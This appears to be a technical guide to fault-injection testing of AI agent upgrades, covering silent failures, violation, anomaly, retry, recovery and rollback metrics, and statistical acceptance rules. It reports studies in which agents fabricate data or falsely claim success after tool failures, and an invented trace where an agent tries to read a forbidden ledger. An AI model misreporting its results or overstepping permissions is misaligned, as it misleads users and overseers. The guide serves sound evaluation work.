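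Whether a model reports a tool failure accurately can also depend on the user's request. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request together with a visible tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. Without special instructions, the models made unsupported claims of success in 22.8% of responses. For the three models with results broken down by type of request, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options and close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. The requests concerned different tasks, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. Still, a sandbox that combines tool failures only with polite, neutral requests could miss these unsupported claims.

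### Prompts and monitors as repairs

A developer whose candidate fails these tests will often change the prompt first. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall and from 15% to 6% for denied permission, but it rose from 38% to 40% for truncated data. Such an instruction doesn't help when an agent believes its data are complete, because the agent sees nothing to report. In Kraishan's study, an instruction to check every result after each call made no measurable difference in the two models that received it.

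Sethi and colleagues had more success with an instruction to begin each answer with a status line reading either OK or FAILED. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, every tool reply in their benchmark was unusable, so the result doesn't show how often the status line would lead a model to reject good data. It also doesn't show whether the line helps when a tool returns half of a table that looks plausible, which a model could easily mark as OK.

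The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents handle faults is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while correct answers stayed at about 45%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. These results can both be right, because Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it in its visible text, which excludes problems noticed only in hidden reasoning. A developer who switches to a reasoning model should repeat the fault tests.

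Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a stronger model that watches the agent after an error. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in the tools' output and recalculates simple totals. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because no error appeared. The code check couldn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

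Some agents can repair the fault themselves. When the researchers let agents change a file's access rights, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers after denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. On a system where the owner has denied access on purpose, that repair would be a violation. The tester has to decide before the run whether denied access is a fault or a deliberate restriction, and the agent's instructions should make the rule clear.

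### Locating the error in a tool call

A wrong final answer doesn't show which part of the tool call went wrong. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) divides a call into choosing a tool, understanding its interface, filling in its arguments, and interpreting its output, and adds the success of the whole task as a fifth stage. An automatic procedure traces each failure to the earliest stage that explains it. For instance, if unclear tool names lead an agent to the wrong tool, its arguments will probably be wrong too, but correcting them would not solve the problem.

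The benchmark has four families of disturbance, divided into 14 subtypes, at three strengths. One family obscures the tools' names and descriptions, and another makes the request indirect, vague or contradictory. A third alters the data the tools return, and the fourth simulates trouble during execution, such as timeouts and conflicting attempts. Seven models produced 15,456 records, including those from undisturbed runs.

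The average success rate was 97.9% without a disturbance. It fell to 91.8% with altered tool descriptions, 77.3% with altered requests, 68.8% with execution problems and 45.5% with altered output. No model reached 60% on altered output. Agents had the most difficulty when the tool returned data that they should not have accepted without checking, which is consistent with the results of Kaynar and colleagues.

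Models judged correctly whether to retry in 94.9% of the cases with execution trouble but gave the right final result in only 73.8%. A tester who checks only whether the candidate retries at the right time would therefore overestimate how well it handles these cases.

The success rate was only 14.2% on the hardest subtype, which removed part of the returned evidence. Success required the original answer, so an agent that honestly reported missing data would also have failed, and the figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents failed silently. In an audit of 60 of these cases, a person could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the mildest, 14 of the 20 medium cases and seven of the 20 strongest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the low score reflects the models' weakness, not impossible tasks. That conclusion doesn't hold for the strongest cases, where an honest report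 of missing data should have counted as correct behaviour.

Knowing which stage failed helps in choosing a repair. In a small trial with GPT-5.4 mini, adding familiar names beside the obscured tool names raised the number of tasks completed from 21 to all 30. With altered requests, many failures looked like wrong arguments but began with the wrong choice of tool, and telling the model to reason about the arguments left its score at 21 out of 30. The procedure for finding the cause isn't always right. Of the 98 failed cases the researchers examined, correcting the stage it identified would have fixed 71.

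Disturbances at different stages can also make each other worse. At medium strength, five selected pairs of disturbances reduced average success to 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful member of each pair alone. In one of the worst pairs, the tools were easy to confuse and the output contained competing values. An agent that is already unsure which tool to call is less likely to recognise the wrong result.

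### Faults that leave no error message

A test that only switches tools off would miss the fault most likely to cause silent failure. In the payload experiment, such a test would have found no fabrication by DeepSeek, although it fabricated in a quarter of the runs with partial data. Every important data source in the sandbox should therefore have at least one fault that returns a valid-looking reply.

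In the revenue example, the tester could return 20 of the 40 orders, the orders from the previous quarter, or all 40 with the amounts in cents labeled as dollars. For the warehouse arm, the tester could make the force sensor stick at 10 newtons. A dead sensor produces an error, so the arm can stop, but a stuck sensor keeps reporting a normal grip while the arm crushes or drops the box.

The tester should also decide what clue would let a careful agent notice the fault. The database might report a count of 40 but return only 20 rows, or an earlier message might mention an order that is missing from the list. Without such a clue, the tester learns little about the agent from a wrong answer, since no agent could have done better. The test still shows how far errors from one bad reply can spread, but the tool is what needs fixing, for example by having it return a row count or the date of the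 data. Kaynar and colleagues don't say how many of their truncated replies contained a clue, so their 38.3% may include mistakes that the agents couldn't have avoided.

Some runs should contain data that look odd but are correct, such as a quarter in which revenue really fell by half. Otherwise a candidate could pass by flagging all data as faulty. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 26.8% of undisturbed trials, so false alarms are common enough to measure.

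In many systems, ordinary code between the tool and the agent checks replies, for example by comparing the number of rows with the reported count. If the tester injects a fault after this check, the test bypasses a protection that would work in use and makes the candidate look worse than it is. When the fault is injected before the check, the check can turn a silent fault into an error message, which agents handle much better. Testing at both points shows how much of the system's safety depends on the check and what would happen if a later upgrade removed it.

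## What to record: success, violations, anomalies, retries and recovery

A tester needs a record of each run that distinguishes the candidate's own failures from those of the checks around it. Every sandbox run in Qin and colleagues' prototype leaves a trace with the capability's version, the task, the inputs and outputs, the duration, the number of retries, anomaly flags, policy hits (presumably times when an action triggered a rule) and recovery triggers. The list doesn't include the injected fault. A usable trace also needs to record the fault's type, strength and seed, the call it targets, whether it fired, and whether it changed anything.

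In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) lost 500 trials on each of two operating systems because the logs lacked a field of this kind. The study injected faults into the runtime that carries out an agent's tool calls, with 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. In the 500 trials on each system, the tool's reply should have gone missing or arrived late after the action had gone through, but the logs did not confirm that this had happened. Xu classed all of these trials as unknown and ran another 500 on each system with receipts from the injector. Writing receipts during a fault can affect the timing, so the injector should write as little as possible.

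Xu also kept a second log at the target, the database that the tool calls changed. This log was separate from the runtime's ledger of its own actions. A tester needs both because their entries can differ.

### Success

A run succeeds if the end state is right and the agent's account of it is accurate:

success rate = successful runs / valid runs

*CoSec* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, computes its rates only from valid runs, which have a complete record and a settled outcome. It reports infrastructure failures and inconclusive trials separately. A tester who does the same should check that the candidate didn't cause the infrastructure failures, since otherwise a candidate could improve its score by crashing the sandbox on difficult tasks. Runs that reach the step limit are failures and belong in the denominator. In Kraishan's study, 27% of trials ended at the limit of 15 tool calls,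 so a higher limit might have changed the results.

For a single action, the two logs give four combinations. The names of the two mismatches come from Xu:

| | The runtime recorded the action as done | The runtime has no record that it finished |
|---|---|---|
| The action took place once | Success | Orphaned effect |
| The action did not take place | Lost effect | Honest failure, if the agent reports it |

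A lost effect becomes a silent failure when the agent tells the user the job is done. An orphaned effect is also risky because the action looks unfinished, so a person or another program may repeat it. A tester who looks only at the database will count an orphaned effect as a success.

When the task asks for an answer, the tester compares it with the correct answer and codes it as correct, an honest failure or a silent failure, much as Kaynar and colleagues did. Borderline cases need a rule set in advance. Kaynar and colleagues did not count an answer as correct if it only mentioned that the results were in a file, because it stated no result. That rule suits a question about revenue, but it would be wrong for a task that asks the agent to write a file.

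The success rate helps to decide whether the candidate is worth having at all. It can mislead because it leaves out how the candidate reached the result. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of web agents, therefore also measures completion under policy:

completion under policy = (1/N) Σ CᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of tasks, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is 1 if it kept to the rules and 0 otherwise. The tester has to compute completion under policy from individual runs, because an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and keeps to the rules in 90% could have done both in anywhere from 80% to 90% of them. An agent that refuses every request would keep to the rules every time, but its completion under policy would be zero.

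### Violations

A violation is an action, attempted or completed, that breaks a stated rule or permission. The usual formula, as in *AI Agent Systems* (2026), divides the runs with a violation by all runs. For permission tests, a narrower denominator is more informative:

violation rate = runs with a violation / runs in which a violation was possible

Suppose five runs out of 500 contain a violation. The usual rate, calculated over all runs, is 1%, but if the agent had an opportunity to break the rule in only 50 runs, it did so in 10% of them. *CoSec* uses this kind of narrower denominator when it measures leaks between communities, counting only trials in which the information and its destination fall under different permissions.

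The tester should count blocked attempts and completed breaches separately. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts a violation only if the forbidden change took effect, and logs the requests that the policy rejected. That count is a fair measure of damage, but it is little help in judging the candidate when an effective guard blocks its requests. Xu's experiment shows this by replaying the same 96 recorded model responses through every version of the runtime. When the authority for an action was missing or out of date, the version without a strict check carried out the action in 100 of 100 trials and the versions with one did so in none, even though the model's output was the same.

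A candidate that attempts 40 forbidden actions has the same rate of completed breaches as one that attempts none if the guard stops all 40. The difference matters once somebody misconfigures the guard or uses the candidate in a setting with a weaker one. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) reports unsafe proposals, blocks by the guard and executed violations as three separate figures. To count attempts, the software has to check each call as soon as the candidate makes it. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two clocks for this. One advances with every event, so that a dangerous call raises an alarm before the tool returns anything. The other advances only after the action has finished and is used to judge progress on the task.

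Violations also differ in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) estimates risk as

risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues use the same product and take the worst violation in each task as that task's severity. Suppose one version commits a trivial violation (severity 1) in ten runs out of 100, and another deletes a customer's records (severity 10) in one run out of 100. Both have a risk of 0.1, though few people would consider them equally fit for use. The average is also unstable. Most agent failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic, so an estimate from 100 runs depends heavily on whether one of the rare cases occurred. The tester should report the number of violations at each severity level and describe the worst one.

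A violation can be a promise, a refusal or a skipped step as well as an action. Under a rubric in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), the reviewer lists every tool call that changed something outside the agent, every promise to make such a change, and every refusal or transfer to a person, then compares the list with the policy. Skipping a required confirmation counts as a violation. The reviewer also separates cases in which the agent gave in to a persistent customer from mistakes such as cancelling the wrong reservation, which helps because the two need different fixes.

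Near-violations need their own count. The policy violation rate used by Qin and colleagues includes episodes that only came close to breaking a rule. By the last round of their upgrade simulation, the rate was 9.4% under the full pipeline, 28.2% when every new version went straight into use, and 10.2% when the original skills stayed in place, but readers can't tell how many of these episodes broke a rule. The paper is also inconsistent about near-violations. In its gripper example they raise the anomaly rate, so one strong grip could count as both a violation and an anomaly. Near-violations belong with the anomalies because they break no rule. It is even better to record the margin, so that a reviewer can decide later what counts as too close. If the gripper's limit is 20 newtons, a peak of 19 leaves a margin of one newton.

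A completed violation is often enough to reject a candidate, whatever its success rate. Blocked attempts show how much the candidate's safety depends on the guard.

### Anomalies

An anomaly is behaviour outside the expected range that breaks no stated rule, such as an unusually strong grip, a long pause or twice the normal number of tool calls:

anomaly rate = runs with at least one anomaly / valid runs

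The expected range comes from the active version's traces. These should cover the same tasks under the same disturbance, because 20 seconds may be normal when a tool times out and strange when it doesn't. The tester needs to set the range before looking at the candidate's results.

A narrow range causes false alarms, and a wide one misses real problems. Suppose version 1.2 grips with an average of 10 newtons and a standard deviation of 1, and a slipping box raises the average to 12. In 1,000 runs, 50 of them with a slip, the results depend on where the tester puts the upper limit of the range:

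| Upper limit | Slips flagged, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 newtons | 42 | 151 |
| 12 newtons | 25 | 22 |
| 13 newtons | 8 | 1 |

No force limit works well here because the two distributions overlap too much. Measuring a better signal, such as how the box moves between the fingers, would help more than adjusting the limit.

Checking many quantities at once adds false alarms. If the tester watches 20 independent quantities and each falls outside its range in 1% of sound runs, about 18% of sound runs will contain at least one anomaly. The tester therefore needs to measure the active version's anomaly rate too, on traces not used to set the ranges, because only the difference between the two versions' rates is informative.

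Qin and colleagues examined a similar trade-off by loosening and tightening all four of their compatibility thresholds by 10%. The screening caught 37.5% of the faulty candidates with the looser thresholds, 75% with the original ones and 100% with the tighter ones. It never rejected a sound candidate, but the sound candidates all scored close to 1. Real ones rarely would, so tighter thresholds could well reject some of them. The published description must also be incomplete, because raising the interface threshold of 0.95 by 10% gives 1.045, and the highest possible score is 1.

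A person should look at the trace when a run is anomalous, but an anomaly alone shouldn't lead to rejection. Version 1.3 grips with 14 newtons, so nearly all its runs fall outside version 1.2's range. The developer may have intended the change, and 14 newtons is well within the limit. The flag is still useful if it prompts somebody to ask whether the boxes can take the extra force. After that, the tester can set a second range around 14 newtons. Otherwise nearly every run will be flagged, and a slip will be impossible to pick out.

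The test environment can also produce errors that the tester did not introduce. In some of Kraishan's undisturbed trials, a tool returned a real error, such as a failed login. Agents rightly reported these errors 90% of the time. A tester who treated every report in an undisturbed run as a false alarm would penalize the more careful agent.

Shi and colleagues score a run in stages, such as everything between finding a reservation and changing it. They argue that when each step is scored in isolation, ordinary retries and harmless observations add noise to the scores, while a single score for the whole run hides where the problem began. For the warehouse arm, natural stages would be approach, grasp, transfer and release.

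### Retries

A retry is a repeat of the same failed call or action:

retries per affected run = repeats of failed calls / runs in which a call failed

Calculating the recovery rate over all runs would mostly measure how often the tools failed. The number of retries helps the developer set a retry limit that is high enough for the agent to get past faults that clear in a second, but low enough that it doesn't waste time on a file it will never be allowed to read.

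If each retry has an independent probability p of clearing the fault, then

P(cleared within n retries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each retry has a 50% chance of clearing the fault (p = 0.5), three retries clear it in 87.5% of cases, and reaching 99% takes seven. An agent limited to three retries uses 1.75 on average, since it needs the second half the time and the third a quarter of the time. On a persistent fault, it always uses all three and gains nothing. These figures assume that retries are independent, which isn't always true. If a server is down for a minute, three retries within two seconds will all fail, so the trace should include the wait before each retry.

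The tester should report retries separately for transient faults, such as timeouts, and persistent faults, such as denied permissions, because a combined average can hide opposite behavior. Suppose half the faults are timeouts and half are denials. One agent retries three times after each timeout and never after a denial, while another does the reverse. Both average 1.5 retries per fault, but only the first behaves sensibly.

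Kaynar and colleagues' results on persistent faults show why a high retry count isn't a sign of quality. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once answered correctly in 45.1% of runs, compared with 10.9% for those that repeated it three or more times. Denied permissions may explain much of the difference, because agents retried more often after a denial and seldom recovered from one.

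The retry count depends on whether repeated calls must have identical arguments. Depending on the type of fault, between 12.5% and 22.2% of Kraishan's disturbed trials contained at least three consecutive calls to one tool after the fault, but the arguments were identical in no more than 1.8% of trials. Most of the repeats were therefore attempts to correct the call, which is often the right response to a renamed parameter. Compared with undisturbed runs of the same task, the disturbed runs took about half a step more for a timeout, 1.5 more for a missing tool and 1.9 more for a renamed parameter. Extra steps are useful to record alongside the retry count because they include the work of finding another way to do the task.

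Retries can multiply between layers of software. Suppose the agent, the tool's client program and the network library each try every request they receive up to three times. One request can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If each call waits ten seconds for a reply, the agent may be stuck for four and a half minutes, while its trace contains only two retries. The tester should count calls at the tool.

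A repeated refund request can pay a customer twice. Xu measured how often such duplicates occur in 200 pairs of trials, where the runtime either crashed just after an action or received the same request again. Three simpler runtimes each repeated the action in 117 pairs. The full version never duplicated an action, because it labelled its requests so that the receiving system could recognise repeats.

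In the later trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler runtimes repeated 66 of 100 actions. They duplicated all 32 alerts and all 34 updates to support tickets, but none of the 34 changes to a case's status. A status change goes through only if the case has the expected previous status, so the second request failed. Writing the same value to a ticket twice leaves it looking correct, so a check of the end state would miss the duplicate, which appears only in the target's log. The duplicate may not matter for a ticket, but it would if each update also emailed the customer.

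### Recovery

Recovery means reaching a correct result or a safe stop after a fault has occurred:

recovery rate = recovered runs / runs in which the fault took effect

Suppose a fault takes effect in 40 runs out of 100 and the candidate recovers in 24 of those 40. Its recovery rate is 24/40, or 60%. Dividing by all 100 runs would give 24%, and counting the 60 unaffected runs as recoveries would give 84%.

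Qin and colleagues list recovery among the sandbox's outputs but don't define it there. Their appendix defines the matching component of the behavioural signature as how often recovery is triggered. That is a different quantity, and a rise in it is ambiguous. The new version may detect more faults, or it may get into trouble more often. Recording triggers and results together resolves this. If recovery began in 32 of the 40 affected runs and succeeded in 24, then

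recovery rate = 32/40 × 24/32 = 80% × 75% = 60%

The developer can now see that the candidate missed a fifth of the faults and that its recovery procedure failed a quarter of the times it ran. The formula assumes that no run recovers without a trigger, so the tester should separately count any that do. Triggers in runs without a fault are false alarms and also need their own count.

The kind of recovery matters as much as the rate, so workarounds, fallbacks and safe stops need separate counts. A workaround completes the task by another route, a fallback completes it with something simpler, such as the previous version of the skill, and a safe stop leaves it unfinished without causing harm. If the three were counted together, a candidate that safely stopped at every fault would have a perfect recovery rate but never finish a task in which a fault occurred.

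A system can also avoid damage without recovering. Xu switched off only the step in which the runtime, after a crash, checks the target to find out what happened. No action took place twice, but in all 100 known cases where the crash came just after the action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. With that step on, it could determine this in every case. In a separate comparison, removing the ledger and its related functions reduced successful recoveries from all 300 to 200.

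These counts are less decisive than they look. Xu built all the trials from 24 cases, and the same researcher built the runtime and its target, so 100 out of 100 doesn't represent 100 independent situations. The distinction between avoiding duplicates and knowing the outcome is still sound, and a tester can check it by comparing the system's own record with the target's after every fault.

Xu's full runtime also had a weakness. It marked an action as finished only if it could save the evidence, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when the injected fault hit the evidence file. Whether this counts as a safe stop depends on the job, since an alert can wait for a person, but somebody may repeat a payment that was left unresolved.

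Recovery time should run from when the fault takes effect until the system reaches a correct result or a safe stop. Averaging only the successful recoveries can favour the worse version. If both versions recover from easy faults in one second, but only the active version recovers from hard ones, in 20 seconds, the candidate will have the lower average because its failed recoveries are not counted. Reporting the share of faults from which each version recovers within a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, avoids this problem.

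### Rollback

Rollback success is a separate quantity, because it measures whether the system can get rid of the candidate and return to the previous version. Qin and colleagues tested this by activating upgraded skills and then disturbing the simulated robot. Their formula is

rollback success rate = rollbacks that restored safe operation / rollbacks triggered

The overall rollback success rate was 79.6% in the results table and 79.8% in the abstract. The rate was 81.7% under actuator delay, 80.0% when the objects' positions shifted, and 78.3% both under sensor noise and under all three disturbances together. Each condition had 60 attempts, so the best and worst differ by two successful rollbacks. The standard deviations across the five random seeds ranged from 11 to 16 percentage points, far more than the differences between conditions. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think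 that rollback is harder under any one of these conditions than under the others.

About one rollback in five failed, even though rolling back is easier in the simulator than on a real robot. The paper acknowledges that PyBullet can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding a box or pressing against a shelf when it has to roll back. The success rate also counts only rollbacks that the monitor triggered, so faults that the monitor missed don't lower it.

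For each rollback, the prototype records the candidate and the previous version, the type of trigger, the time taken, the state afterwards and whether the recovery succeeded. A tester should also record how many times a rollback was needed but never began.

### Coding one trace

In this invented run, a customer asks an airline agent to move a booking to the evening flight and charge the €40 fee. The tester has set the payment tool to carry out the charge but return no reply to the first two calls. Each call times out after ten seconds.

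| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The request arrives |
| 2 s | The agent reads the booking |
| 4 s | The agent charges €40. The charge goes through, but no reply comes |
| 14 s | The call times out |
| 15 s | The agent repeats the charge with the same identifier. The payment system recognises it and doesn't charge again, and again no reply comes |
| 25 s | The second call times out |
| 26 s | The agent tries to open the airline's payment ledger, which it has no permission to read. The runtime blocks the call |
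| 28 s | The agent reads the customer's receipts, which it is allowed to do, and finds one charge of €40 |
| 30 s | The agent moves the booking |
| 32 s | The agent tells the customer that the booking has changed and the fee is paid |

Under the same fault, the active version makes between three and five tool calls. The tester would code the run as follows:

| Measure | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
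| Success | Yes | The booking is right, the customer paid once, and the agent's message is accurate |
| Violations | One attempted, none completed | The agent tried to read a forbidden ledger. Severity is low, since it could not have changed anything |
| Anomalies | One | It made six tool calls, one more than the active version's maximum |
| Retries | One | Only the second charge repeats a failed call. Reading the receipts is a new action |
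| Recovery | Triggered and successful, by a workaround, in 24 seconds | The fault took effect at 4 seconds and the agent confirmed the payment at 28 |

A report that listed only completed breaches would make this run look faultless. The blocked call is worth investigating, since the agent may have tried to access the ledger only because it couldn't confirm the payment. If so, giving the agent a permitted way to look up a charge might prevent the attempt.

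None of the five measures includes the run's total time of 32 seconds, which should have its own column. Qin and colleagues include execution time in the behavioural signature but not in the sandbox's outputs, so those outputs alone aren't enough to calculate all six averages used in their behavioural check. An anomaly flag is a poor substitute because it shows that a run was slow but not by how much.

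In Xu's undisturbed trials, the simplest runtime and the full one each completed all 1,000 of their operations, and neither blocked a legitimate one. But on Windows, the simplest managed about 20.6 operations a second and the full one managed three, a difference that the other columns would not show. The timing column should also contain more than an average. The two runtimes' median times differed by only about 0.09 seconds, but their 95th percentiles, the times that the slowest 5% of operations exceeded, differed by 1.32 seconds. A robot that picks boxes from a moving conveyor is most likely to miss a box during those slow operations.

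## How many runs to make and how to decide

After the runs, the tester has five measures for two versions under several disturbances. Some will probably favour the candidate and others the active version, so anyone who wants version 1.3 in use can find a reason for it. The team therefore needs to agree on a decision rule before it sees any results.

### The order of work

1. Write the acceptance rule. It states which conditions and measures count, how large a loss is tolerable, how many runs to make, and what happens if the result is unclear.
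2. Run the active version and the candidate on the same tasks, with the same seeds and faults. Alternate between them, so that a slow network doesn't affect only one version.
3. Reset the environment before every run, including files, databases, caches and the robot's starting position.
4. Separate infrastructure failures from candidate failures. If the simulator crashes before the candidate has done anything, repeat the run for both versions and report how often this happened.
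5. Apply the rule as written.
6. Give every revised candidate a new identity and test it again from the start.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends most of these steps for software agents and describes how easily a paired test can go wrong. In one of Jarmak's own experiment designs, one version received a modified copy of a code repository and the other the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the two versions were doing different work, even though their tasks had the same names. Skipping the reset causes a similar problem, because a file left over from one run can help the next.

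Leaving out infrastructure failures can hide a real difference between the candidate and the active version. Suppose the simulator crashed in six of the candidate's runs and none of the active version's. The tester can recalculate the results with all six counted as failures. If that would change the decision, the team has to find out why the crashes happened before deciding.

A revised candidate needs a new identity because a passing result applies only to the exact files that produced it. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a faulty candidate will pass by luck. If ten faulty candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The record should therefore show how many earlier revisions failed. Each new test should include some tasks that the developer hasn't seen, as well as the tasks that exposed earlier failures.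 Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends keeping the tasks that exposed failures permanently, even if a candidate fails them. Song also forbids an automatic optimiser from changing the pass criteria for its own candidate.

### Sample size for rare violations

If a candidate breaks a rule with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

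(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Runs, none with a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 150 runs without a violation, the candidate's true violation rate could still be as high as 2%, or once in every 50 runs. A candidate with a true rate of 1% would complete 150 runs without a violation 22% of the time. If the tester sees one violation in 150 runs, the upper bound on the true rate rises to about 3.1%.

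Only runs in which a violation was possible count towards n. The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task may not be. If the arm always avoids a forbidden zone in one warehouse layout, 150 runs in that layout are weak evidence about how it behaves in others.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate that one team used for four weeks, across more than 20 internal releases of an application. No build that passed the gate later triggered a rollback. Even if 20 builds had passed, the same formula would give an upper bound of about 14% on the rollback rate.

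### Sample size for a drop in success

Success rates vary from run to run, so a single run of each version can be misleading. In one of Jarmak's tests, one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another after a single run of each, and a difference of 0.300 on one task contributed to that gap. After three runs of each, the overall difference was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the two configurations scored the same on that task. Jarmak averaged the three runs of each task before comparing the configurations, so the test had five observations, one for each task. Counting every run separately would have given 15 observations and made the result look more certain than it was.

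*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression tests of agents, gives a formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the active version and the candidate, α is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has got worse, and β is the chance of missing a real drop. Each z is the matching point on the standard normal distribution. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the first factor is about 6.18.

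| Active version | Candidate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 538 |
| 90% | 80% | 155 |
| 90% | 70% | 47 |
| 70% | 55% | 126 |

With 50 runs of each version, a team can detect a collapse in performance but will usually miss a five-point drop. Before setting the budget, the team has to decide which of these it needs to detect.

*AgentAssay* also allows the verdict "inconclusive" when the interval around a success rate includes the required level. If the required level is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs and passes after about 200. If the rule allowed only pass or fail, the tester would have to guess at 50 and 100 runs.

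Testing in batches can save runs, but stopping as soon as the result looks good makes false findings more likely. The sequential probability ratio test avoids this. After each run, it updates a measure of how well the results fit a good candidate compared with a bad one, and stops when that measure crosses one of two preset limits. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good candidate and a 10% chance of accepting the bad one. A fixed-length test needs about 100 runs, while the sequential test needs about 54 on average. The paper's example gives an average of 34 runs for the bad candidate, but its formula gives about 54 for that candidate too.

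### Comparing the versions task by task

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the tester can ignore the tasks on which they had the same result. Let b be the number of tasks on which only the candidate succeeded, c the number on which only the active version did, and n the total. Then

difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The 95% interval is roughly the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is usually narrower than the interval for two separate samples, because a task that is hard for both versions no longer adds noise.

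McNemar's test, which both Jarmak and Song recommend for results of this kind, uses the same counts. If the versions are equally good, each task on which they differ is as likely to favour one as the other. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

Pairing can't make up for having too few pairs. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) compared agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 in matched settings with the same seeds. In one group, Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 lower, but that figure came from a single pair.

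Pairing also doesn't correct a biased grader. If a language model judges the answers, it may make different mistakes on the new version's style of answer than on the old one's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) sets out to test whether such errors bias comparisons between versions. Until that is settled, it is safer to check the end state with ordinary code where possible, and otherwise to have a person grade a sample of answers from both versions.

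### A margin for "not worse than"

A team often wants to know only whether the candidate is no worse than the active version. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this. Suppose the active version succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the candidate in 15 of 20. The candidate is 15 points behind, with a 95% interval from 38 points worse to 8 points better. The interval includes zero, so the loss isn't statistically significant, but the candidate could be much worse. If the team accepts every candidate without a significant loss, a worse candidate is more likely to pass when the team makes fewer runs.

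The remedy is to set a margin, the largest loss the team would accept. With a margin of five points, the candidate passes if the whole interval lies above −5 and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes −5, the result is inconclusive. A small sample now makes the candidate less likely to pass, because it widens the interval.

If both versions really succeed 90% of the time, a team needs about 565 runs of each for an 80% chance of confirming that the candidate is within five percentage points. With paired runs, about 283 tasks are enough if the versions' results differ on 9% of tasks. A ten-point margin needs only about a quarter as many runs, so it is tempting to choose one. But teams should set the margin by how much harm extra failures would do, and a team that can't make enough runs should report an inconclusive result.

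### Many measures and many faults

False findings add up across comparisons just as false alarms do across anomaly checks. Comparing five measures under each of four kinds of fault makes 20 comparisons. If the versions are identical and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%.

The Holm correction, which *AgentAssay* uses, keeps that overall chance at 5%. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equal. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The first p-value that isn't below its limit, and all larger ones, don't count as findings.

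The correction also makes real regressions harder to find, so it suits a search for differences better than a safety check. It isn't needed if the candidate must be shown to be good enough in every condition, because a candidate that is too weak in one condition would still have to pass there by luck, however many other conditions there are. The risk with this rule is that sound candidates fail. A sound candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks has only a 12% chance of passing them all.

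It helps to name a few decisive conditions in the acceptance rule and use the rest to search for problems. If one of the other conditions gives a worrying result, the tester can repeat it with new seeds and base the decision on the new runs.

### A worked decision

In this invented case, an airline wants to replace its customer-service agent's rebooking routine. The tester has 100 different tasks. Each version attempts every task once under normal conditions and once while the reservation tool is down and the agent has to use a slower backup.

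| | Normal conditions | Tool outage |
|---|---|---|
| Active version | 90% | 70% |
| Candidate | 95% | 55% |
| Tasks on which only the candidate succeeded | 7 | 5 |
| Tasks on which only the active version succeeded | 2 | 20 |
| Difference | +5 points | −15 points |
| 95% interval, paired | −0.8 to +10.8 | −24.3 to −5.7 |
| 95% interval, if the samples were separate | −2.3 to +12.3 | −28.3 to −1.7 |

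The improvement under normal conditions could be due to chance, since coin tosses would split nine tasks at least as unevenly as 7 to 2 about 18% of the time. The loss during an outage is much harder to explain by chance, with a p-value of about 0.004. The loss would count as a finding under the Holm correction if its p-value were the smallest of ten, but not if it were the smallest of 20.

The airline's records show that outages affect 5% of use. The weighted averages are then

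active version: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%

candidate: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 55% = 93%

The candidate is four points ahead, with a paired interval from −1.5 to +9.5. If the acceptance rule allows the weighted average to fall by no more than five points, the candidate passes.

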